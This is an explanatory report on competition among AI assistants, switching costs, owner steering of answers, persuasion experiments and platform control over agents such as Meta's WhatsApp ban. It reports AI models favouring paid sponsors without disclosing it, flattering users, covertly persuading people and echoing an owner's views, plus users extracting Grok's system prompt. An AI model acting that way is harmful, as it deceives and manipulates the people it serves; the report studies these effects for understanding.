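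The true lag is probably longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their makers cannot practise for, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. A six-month lag may hardly matter for drafting letters or summarising a benefits file, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defence, where the opponent may have the newest model.

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. A ministry in Brussels or Jakarta that wants the best model can choose among several companies, but all of them are subject to the US government.

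### Business use and cloud computing

Business use is much harder to measure. Companies often connect their own software directly to a model through an application programming interface (API), and none of that use appears in web traffic. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so the estimate is not independent. DeskTime, which makes time-tracking software, put Claude's share of AI use in offices at 8.56%, according to Finance.ua's *Google скорочує відставання від OpenAI завдяки зростанню Gemini*. The first figure measures spending by companies and the second measures use by office staff, so a few software firms with very large bills could account for much of the difference. Neither figure shows one company in control of business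 use, but the data are not good enough to rule that out in a particular industry.

Businesses have not adopted open-weight models as readily as the short lag would suggest. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models, which customers can use only through the owner or its partners, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, because applications depend on one supplier's features. Better quality, easier set-up and technical support could also explain much of closed models' lead.

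According to Brookings, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, though Akimitsu's concentration score for this layer is below the official threshold. But cloud figures include ordinary storage and business software, so they are a poor guide to who controls the specialised chips that AI needs. They also leave out the data centres that AI developers build for themselves.

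### Why competing models can leave users where they are

The company behind an AI assistant chooses which models its users get. Microsoft's Copilot uses models from both OpenAI and Microsoft, and Perplexity sends its users' questions to models from other companies. If a rival develops a better model, an assistant company can license it or release an improved model of its own a few weeks later. Either way, its users get better answers and have little reason to switch assistants.

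The evidence fits this account. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands several times, but ChatGPT's monthly web visits stayed within a narrow range. Competition lowered the prices that developers pay. Between May and October 2026, for example, the price of output from Anthropic's flagship model fell from $25 to $20 per million tokens (the word pieces that companies use to bill for text). A software firm can benefit by sending its next request to a cheaper model, but a user whose assistant has stored details about her family, her job and her half-finished tax return benefits much less.

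AI platforms can also lose the users they have. Perplexity built a following as an assistant that relied largely on other companies' models, but its web visits fell by 60% in the year to October 2026, probably in part because the model makers' own assistants began to search the web and cite sources, which had been Perplexity's speciality.

### Forces towards concentration

Training a frontier model costs a lot before anyone uses it, while serving each additional user costs comparatively little. Suppose training costs $2 billion a year and serving each user costs $2 a year. A company with a billion users spends $4 per user, while one with 50 million spends $42. The smaller company must charge more, find investors who will cover the loss, or use a cheaper model.

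The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analyse this cost structure in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They describe competition among the leading developers as fierce but find economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. (Economies of scope arise when one expensive model can serve many products.) Their two main worries are tipping, where a leader's advantages reinforce one another until rivals can no longer catch up, and vertical integration, where one company owns several layers and can favour its own products in each. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, goes further, judging that the industry already seems likely to become less competitive because the large technology companies control computing, data, models and distribution.

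Fixed costs have not yet had that effect among the leaders, partly because progress is so fast. A developer whose model stays ahead for seven weeks has little time to recover its cost before paying for the next one. Newcomers can also learn from published work and train a model almost as good for less. But if the cost of staying near the frontier keeps rising faster than investors' willingness to pay it, the number of developers will shrink, however quickly the survivors overtake one another.

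**Usage data** could strengthen a leading platform in two ways, which Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish in their 2023 paper on data-enabled learning. A company can learn from all its customers together and improve the product for everyone, as Google did with search clicks. This produces something like a network effect. The company can also learn from one customer's repeated use and improve the product for that customer, which creates a switching cost.

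There is little sign so far that pooled learning decides which company has the best model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Epoch AI's index for 84 days in the summer of 2024, and even in February 2025 Claude had only 1.4% of the seven assistants' web visits. Anthropic therefore took the lead without an audience as large as ChatGPT's. This may change as companies train agents on records of real tasks, such as someone successfully renewing a passport online, because these records are harder to find than text.

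**Default placement and bundling** are available mainly to companies that already own another widely used product. Google paid heavily to be the default in search, but it can promote Gemini on Android phones and in its own search engine without paying anyone. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* calls it almost certain that Google does this. Gemini's share of web visits rose from 5.6% in February 2025 to 28.6% in June 2026. Placement can't account for all of that growth, because some of it followed the release of a much better model, Gemini 3, as Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) points out. Gemini then lost share for four months in a row, even though it still had the same placement.

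Microsoft's experience is more discouraging for anyone relying on defaults. In spring 2026, US visits to Copilot's website roughly doubled, then fell back. During the surge, about two-thirds of visitors left after seeing one page, and Momentic suspects that another Microsoft product was sending them there. Bundling probably works better at the office, where Copilot comes inside Word and Excel and the employer has already paid for it. Because Copilot then seems free, a rival assistant has to add enough value to justify its full price. The OECD team found that Copilot's use depended largely on Microsoft's other products, and web figures miss most of that use.

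**Cloud partnerships** tie model developers to companies that also compete with them. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total in return for equity or a share of revenue, along with some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a developer to change cloud supplier, leave other AI companies short of computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a rival's technology. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

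Some of these ties have since loosened. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, and a month later Anthropic added Microsoft to Amazon and Google as a supplier. Each cloud company has less power over a developer that has three suppliers. But the same three companies earn money from the leading developers whichever one wins, so they have less reason to support a newcomer.

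### What it costs to leave

An assistant that remembers its user becomes more useful over the months as it stores details about her, such as her nut allergy, the formal tone she uses when writing to her landlord, and the fact that the money in her account is a loan from her brother. A rival starts with none of these details, so switching means the time and annoyance of teaching it whatever she can't export.

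A simple calculation shows when this locks her in. She switches if

monthly advantage of the rival × months she expects to use it > cost of re-teaching it

Suppose the rival is worth $5 a month more to her and she expects to use it for 12 months, a gain of $60. If she values the time and trouble of re-teaching at $40, she switches and is $20 better off. If she values them at $100, she stays, although she knows the other assistant is better.

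In this invented example, switching costs the user $100 and she looks 12 months ahead, so her supplier can be worse than its rival by up to $8.33 a month before she leaves. The supplier can use that margin to charge more, show more advertisements or impose rules she dislikes. The switching cost also grows with use, so she might be able to leave easily in her first year but be stuck by her third, without ever having decided to commit.

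Rapid progress in models can make lock-in worse, because a rival's lead may end before it repays the cost of switching. Suppose a rival assistant is worth $5 a month more to a user than her present one, which is likely to catch up in seven weeks. The rival's advantage is then worth only about $8 in total, so even a $40 switching cost is far too high. A user who expects the lead to keep changing does best to stay put, and an incumbent can keep her by being good enough most of the time. A rival would need an advantage that lasts, such as a lower price or a promise not to show advertisements.

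An organisation that switches AI suppliers has to do more than re-teach an assistant. A housing office, for example, would have to rewrite its instructions to the model, test them again on old cases, retrain staff and repeat its security checks. Sometimes a supplier forces migration costs on its customers. According to Brookings, when OpenAI changed the way software connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, even if their developers stayed with OpenAI.

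### How much people switch

Using two assistants avoids most of the cost in that calculation, because a user can keep the old one while trying the new one. About 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also use Gemini in the same week, according to data from the research firm Yipit reported by The Decoder. The other 80% may use a different assistant, or use Gemini through its app, but the figure doesn't suggest that people routinely compare answers. The OECD team found that users of smaller chatbots almost always use one of the big three as well, so a smaller company that gains a user is seldom taking one away from ChatGPT.

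People also react to how a company behaves. Sensor Tower noted that ChatGPT uninstalls rose around the time of OpenAI's reported agreement with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and visits to Claude's website more than doubled from February to March. The timing suggests that the refusal attracted users, although Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl that February. ChatGPT's web traffic stayed within its usual range, so many new Claude users may have kept using ChatGPT.

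Several companies could share the market for a long time if they appeal to different users. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), by the economic consultancy Charles River Associates, makes this case using worldwide app data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found little evidence that assistants grew at each other's expense. Major launches tended to enlarge the whole market, and three different business strategies gained ground at once. But the market was growing very fast then, so a company could gain users without taking them from rivals. From May to October 2026, total web visits to the seven assistants rose by only about 3%. ChatGPT and Claude gained 784 million monthly visits between them while the other five lost 467 million, which looks much more like a contest for the same users.

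The best direct evidence on switching concerns software developers. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Developers adopted new models within weeks, and many applications used several models at once. Some new models mostly took business from existing ones, while others brought in new demand. Fradkin concluded that models differ enough for their makers to keep customers and some power over prices despite rapid progress. But OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most users, because they chose a service designed for switching, where they can try a new model by changing a line of code. Switching would be much harder for a housing office that has spent a year building its procedures around one model.

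## How can an AI assistant steer what its users see, buy and believe?

A user who stays with one assistant for years gives its owner many chances to influence her, most of which don't require lying. The owner can leave out a source, put one product first or describe one side of an argument more favorably. The user usually sees only the finished answer and has nothing to compare it with.

### Where the owner can intervene

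Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether her city should cap rents. The company that makes the assistant has some influence over the answer before she types anything. In training, it rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others, which affects how the model responds to everyone. It also starts each conversation with system instructions that tell the model how to behave and that users do not normally see. The assistant may also load stored notes on what she has told it before. After she asks, it may search for sources, rank them and write an answer, and the company can add an advertisement. The model can also refuse to answer.

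| Point of intervention | What the owner could do with the rent question | Could she notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward answers that favour landlords | Hardly, because every answer has the same slant |
| System instructions | Tell the model to stress the harms of rent caps | Only if the text leaks, the company publishes it or the model follows it clumsily |
| Choice of sources | Leave tenants' groups out of the search | She can check the sources it cites, but not the ones it left out |
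| Ranking | Put a landlords' study first | She sees the order but not the reason for it |
| Wording | Attach doubts to one side's evidence only | Rarely from one answer |
| Stored memory | Pick the argument that suits her money worries | She can read the saved notes in some products, but can't tell which ones affected the answer |
| Advertising | Sell a place to a letting agency | Yes, if the ad has a label and its own space; probably not if it is part of the answer |
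| Refusal | Decline to discuss rent caps | Yes, though a vague answer is harder to recognise |

System instructions are the easiest of these to change. Retraining a model takes time and money, but one employee can edit a paragraph of instructions and, within minutes, change the answers every user gets.

### What owners have done

The best-documented cases concern Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also answers questions on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025 users got Grok to display its system instructions, which included one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added that instruction without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised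 change to the system instructions and started publishing them.

In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code change that, for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. That same week, according to The New York Times, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead.

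These incidents became public because the steering was crude or because Musk announced it. An owner who made a small, consistent change to which sources the assistant uses might never be caught, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often steering happens.

Chinese companies restrict their AI models' political answers because, since August 2023, China's rules for public AI services have required them to uphold "core socialist values". In January 2025 the security firm Promptfoo asked DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 questions on sensitive Chinese topics, and it refused about 85% of them. Users of DeepSeek's own app also saw it start an answer and then delete it. Slanted answers are harder to notice than refusals. A US government evaluation that September reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The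 evaluator works for a rival government, but anyone can repeat the test because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. The open weights also let Perplexity retrain R1 to answer the questions it had refused.

Advertising is the most openly commercial kind of steering. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) notes early advertising in Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Gemini. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising in a chatbot a "last resort", but in January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest plans. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot influence the answers, and the marketing firm Goodie reports that the advertisements appear below the answer, not inside it. Google sells advertisements alongside the AI answers in its search engine. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would not carry advertisements.

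An advertisement below an assistant's answer is similar to one beside search results. The company would gain far more influence by letting a sponsor affect the answer itself. No public evidence shows that a leading assistant secretly does this, but the companies have a growing financial incentive to try it.

### Deliberate steering and unintended bias

It can be hard to tell whether an owner meant to slant an answer. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for posts by the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering questions about topics such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said that nobody had told the model to do this, and that it had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked up its owner's instead. xAI then changed the model's instructions. Evidence of deliberate steering has to come from an instruction, a payment or an internal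 message, because a slanted answer looks the same whether or not the owner intended it.

Some slants are probably unintended. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), nine models drafted social media posts from a given argument or polished posts that people had written. The models introduced biases in consistent directions, though they were asked only to help with the writing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports five studies in which 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from a leading model. The help distorted readers' impressions of where the writers stood. A biased popular assistant does more harm to public debate than one person's clumsy editor because it pushes millions of posts the same way.

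People also tend to defer to a biased AI. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a built-in bias. They changed their minds about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

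A company may also discover an accidental bias and keep it because it helps the business. The Transmitter describes a study in *Science* in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and were more willing to return. A company that measures success by return visits has little reason to remove such flattery, even if it never planned it.

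### Four predicted harms

Kapoor and colleagues predict that company-controlled platform agents will cause four kinds of harm. Each one already exists in milder form on today's platforms.

They expect surveillance to get worse because an agent will know its user as well as a close friend does. Today's targeted advertising slightly changes the behaviour of a huge audience but hardly affects any one person. An agent could instead choose when to approach each person and which argument to use. Meta already collects this kind of data, and since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. No one has demonstrated that an agent can manipulate individuals more precisely, and studies of tailored messages have had conflicting results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts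 a 2024 study, in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile worked better, with larger experiments from 2025 in which personalisation made little difference.

Market design here means a platform's power to arrange who trades with whom. Today a traveller can sometimes book a second stay directly with the owner of an Airbnb flat, and a shopper can do her own research. If they leave all of this to an AI agent, the company that owns it has more room to favour its own products or those of paying partners. OpenAI openly introduced a mild version of this with Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025. It charged sellers a fee on purchases made inside ChatGPT and said that, when several sellers offered the same product, the ranking could take into account whether each one used Instant Checkout.

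An agent that reads the internet for its user controls her attention, because it decides what she sees and how it is presented. Evidence that AI shifts attention comes from a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not, though part of this gap may exist because the summaries were used for simpler questions. Kapoor and colleagues expect this control to change users' beliefs and desires over time, but nobody has yet followed users for long enough to find out.

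Enforcing the company's own rules is the most familiar of the four, since assistants refuse requests every day. The prediction is that an agent handling most of a person's digital life could also monitor all of it for forbidden behaviour and block actions in advance. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that skilled users can get around the present safeguards, but think they are strong enough to constrain most people. No company is known to monitor and block its users' actions across their digital lives in this way.

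### What people buy when the assistant has a sponsor

Experiments can show how much a company could steer users by letting sponsors influence its assistant's answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to recommend a flight. The system instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model favour certain airlines that paid the company a commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

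In a related test, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured the sponsor less often, failed to disclose it 98% of the time. Models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% against 49%), although nobody had told them to treat richer people differently.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats the flight test with twelve models and reports a similar baseline result. It also reports that a user's instruction of about thirty tokens, asking for a table, defeated the sponsored recommendations. Few people are likely to add this instruction unless they already suspect a problem.

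These tests measured what models recommend, whereas *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each participant used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models.

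| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

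The last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

The model's wording had a large effect, while switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Labels did not reduce the effect of the wording by a statistically significant amount. The models praised the sponsored books, but the models' success was linked more closely to how they treated the other books, which they described briefly or with warnings. This link is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which tactics a model used.

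The stakes in this experiment were low because participants expected a free book, and most preferred a $1 bonus to keeping the one they had chosen. People would probably check more carefully before buying a washing machine or taking out a loan. But a real company could match sponsors to each user's tastes, while this experiment assigned them at random.

An AI agent that does the buying itself removes even that check. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents choose among eight products in a mock online shop while randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label multiplied the odds of a purchase by about 2.9 (a coefficient of 1.06), which would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 24%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same label would raise it from 10% to 43%. A "Sponsored"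 label slightly lowered the chance for every model they tested.

The agents' choices also depended on where products appeared on the page. All favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and telling them to ignore position hardly helped. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted between products that had not changed. Google presumably did not intend this, but if millions of people shopped through one agent, a routine update could ruin a seller overnight.

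Sellers can exploit such habits too. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description so that the agents would choose it more often. The product's share rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, in one case by more than 23 percentage points. So parties other than an assistant's owner can steer it, but only the owner can do so without guessing how it works.

### Writing assistants and their users' opinions

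An assistant can also influence users' opinions when they haven't asked for its own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. Their answers in a later survey also moved towards its view.

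Some of the same researchers confirmed the result with newer tools and more subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, covers two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty or voting rights for felons while an autocomplete tool made biased suggestions. Their views moved nearly half a point towards the suggested position on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could confirm that those opinions had changed. The suggestions also shifted views more than showing people the same arguments as ordinary text did.

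Most participants did not notice the influence. Warning them beforehand or telling them afterwards did not reduce the shift in their opinions, which suggests that remedies relying on disclosure may not work. But the final survey came straight after the writing task, so these experiments didn't measure how long the new opinions lasted.

### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested open persuasion on a much larger scale. Nearly 77,000 British participants discussed political issues with 19 models. Additional training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%, while personalisation added little. The company that runs an assistant can use both training and instructions in this way. The most persuasive versions made many factual claims, which tended to be less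 accurate.

Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also cites experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025) with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

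Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites two earlier meta-analyses that found AI models about as persuasive as humans, but newer models have done better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved participants' ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

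Debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them still did worse than it did. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under those limits. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

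A second outcome was how much participants donated. After talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, they could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not make such contests fair, because the supplier could still decide which positions its model will argue for. If both campaigns in a referendum rent the same model and it argues well for only one of them, the supplier has helped that side, even if it publishes nothing itself.

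Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, roughly 40% of it remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

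How well persuasion survives opposing sources is less clear. The experiments gave each participant one persuader per issue, whereas real voters hear from both sides. The follow-up is a rough test, since participants had spent months among news reports, friends and campaigners, but it can't separate the effect of opposing arguments from forgetting. Older research by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that competing messages tend to cancel out when people hear them together, but that people who hear them weeks apart often follow the latest one. That suggests an assistant that a voter consults just before an election would have an advantage over one she consulted months earlier.

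### How many votes could one assistant move?

Imagine an election with two candidates and 10 million voters. Suppose 30% of them consult the same assistant about the election, and 2% of those change sides as a result:

10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 60,000 votes

If 60,000 of 10 million voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 120,000 votes, or 1.2 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. A candidate who would have won 50.5% to 49.5% would instead lose 49.9% to 50.1%. In 2016, Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each.

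The calculation assumes that all the switches go the same way and last until polling day, and that no rival campaign or assistant wins any of these voters back. If half of the assistant's users already support the candidate it favours, it has to convert 4% of the rest to switch 2% of all its users. If only 14% of the effect lasted, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the assistant would move 8,400 votes and change the margin by less than 0.2 points.

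The 2% figure does not come from an experiment. A 10-point shift on an agreement scale does not mean that 10% of people change their vote, because most may only move from strong to mild support. Participants in these studies were also paid volunteers who talked about politics for a quarter of an hour, which few users do unprompted. Evidence from real campaigns is another reason for doubt. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election.

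The experiments could also underestimate an assistant's influence. A user may consult her assistant every day and believe it to be neutral, whereas a canvasser visits once and the voter knows which side he supports. The assistant could therefore renew a small effect before it fades. To measure this directly, researchers would have to bias an assistant in secret and follow the same users for months, which would be very hard to justify ethically during a real election.

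## Who decides which AI assistants and services can reach users?

An AI assistant can influence only the people it reaches, and another company often controls whether it can reach them. Meta decides which chatbots may answer messages in WhatsApp, and Amazon is trying to decide which AI agents may shop on its website. Companies that make AI models can also cut off other firms' access to the models their products run on.

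### Why platforms and agents come into conflict

When a woman looks for a kettle on a large shopping site, she scrolls past sponsored kettles that sellers pay the site to show her. An AI agent shopping for her can read the listings, ignore the advertisements and return with one kettle. The site may still make the sale, but it loses the chance to show her anything else. If the agent compares several sites, its maker also influences which shop gets the order, and sellers may start paying the maker for a good position.

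Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, argue that the largest platforms will fight back against AI agents. They define a superplatform as the main gateway to many other companies' information or services, with control over the traffic and how to make money from it, and give Google and Amazon as examples. A superplatform profits from deciding what users see and from recording what they do, and an agent's maker could take over both.

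They consider three responses:

- **Building its own agent.** Amazon's agent can shop and Uber's can book a ride, but neither can plan a trip that involves a flight, a hotel and a taxi from different companies.
- **Closing or charging for its API.** This stops agents that connect through the API, but not those that read the screen and click as a person would.
- **Interfering with agents.** A platform could design pages that confuse software without troubling people, so that an agent scrolls in circles or picks a promoted product. It would have to do this without knowing which model the agent uses or what the user asked for.

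Lin and colleagues predict that platforms will interfere with AI agents, but do not endorse it. Their argument depends on how a platform earns its money. It fits Google's advertising-funded search engine well, but Amazon also takes a commission on sales, whether a person or an agent places the order. A hotel that sells no advertising might welcome agents.

Open blocking has also worked better than expected. In December 2025, ByteDance released a phone assistant that could operate other companies' apps by tapping through them. Within days, users reported that WeChat, China's main messaging app, was logging them out, and ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat. Platforms have a strong motive to resist agents, but they may be able to block them openly rather than sabotage them in secret.

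### Should the platform or the user control access?

Zhang and Xu, whose model of platform vetoes appeared earlier, ask who should decide whether an agent may work inside a user's account. They propose a "delegation right" with four limits: the user can withdraw it at any time; the agent acts as her representative, not as a new account holder; the agent can do only what she may already do; and the right covers only her use of the account. It does not entitle an agent to get around security checks or collect other people's data.

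In their model, a user, an agent's maker and a platform each invest before bargaining over the gains. The three split the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which they could join. The invented figures below show why a veto matters.

| | Platform can veto the agent | User can authorise the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if all three cooperate | $12 | $12 |
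| Gain if the platform does not cooperate | $0 | $9 |
| Platform's share | $4 | $1 |
| Share of the user and the maker together | $8 | $11 |

The platform adds value only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders. With a veto, it then adds the full $12, so it gets a third of that, or $4. Without a veto, it adds only $3, so it gets $1.

Now suppose the user and the maker could spend $2.50 on an improvement that raises the gain by $3, whether or not the platform cooperates. If the platform has a veto, it takes $1 of the increase. That leaves them $2, less than the improvement costs, so they don't make it. If the user can authorise the agent, they keep the whole $3 and go ahead.

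These figures leave out the harm that user control can cause. An agent can overload a website, expose a friend's messages or make fraud harder to detect. Its maker bears only part of this harm, so it spends too little on safety. As a compromise, Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents that meet checkable standards for authorisation, security, record-keeping and data use. Certified agents would get protected access, and the platform could refuse any others.

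Certification does best in the paper's simulations, but these use illustrative parameter values, not estimates from a real dispute. The paper also finds that the best rule depends on the service. User control suits services whose value comes mostly from the agent and the user's own effort, while platform control suits those where other people's privacy or the security of the system matters most. How well certification works also depends on who writes the standards, because a platform that writes them could recover its veto by making them impossible to meet.

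### Meta and the rival assistants on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has an API that lets businesses answer customers' messages, and AI companies used it to offer general-purpose assistants. Users could message ChatGPT like any other contact, and OpenAI reported that 50 million people did so, according to *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026). Meta, which owns WhatsApp, offers its own assistant, Meta AI, in the same app.

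On 15 October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business API from 15 January 2026. The ban would still let an airline, for example, use a chatbot to answer passengers. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw their assistants. Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil soon won exemptions for users there.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation on 4 December. It sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal list of its concerns, on 9 February 2026. In *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), it took the preliminary view that WhatsApp was probably dominant among messaging apps in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and that Meta was probably abusing that position.

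Meta replied on 2 March and changed its policy two days later. Dataconomy reported that AI companies could return to WhatsApp in Europe for the next 12 months if they paid between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. The fee applied to every message that did not follow a preset template, which would include almost anything an assistant writes. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) confirmed in March that other businesses would still pay nothing for such messages when they replied to a customer within the permitted time.

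For a user who receives ten messages a day, the monthly cost to the AI company would be:

10 × 30 × €0.0490 = €14.70 in the cheapest country

10 × 30 × €0.1323 = €39.69 in the most expensive

A standard paid subscription to a leading assistant has typically cost about $20 a month, and most users pay nothing. A provider whose assistant split one answer into three messages would also pay three times.

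In April, the European Commission also said the fee had the same effect as the ban, in *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*. Meta then offered free access for one month in May, but the Commission still ordered it to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

On 9 June 2026, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp. Such a temporary order requires an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. The order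 lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that AI companies did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

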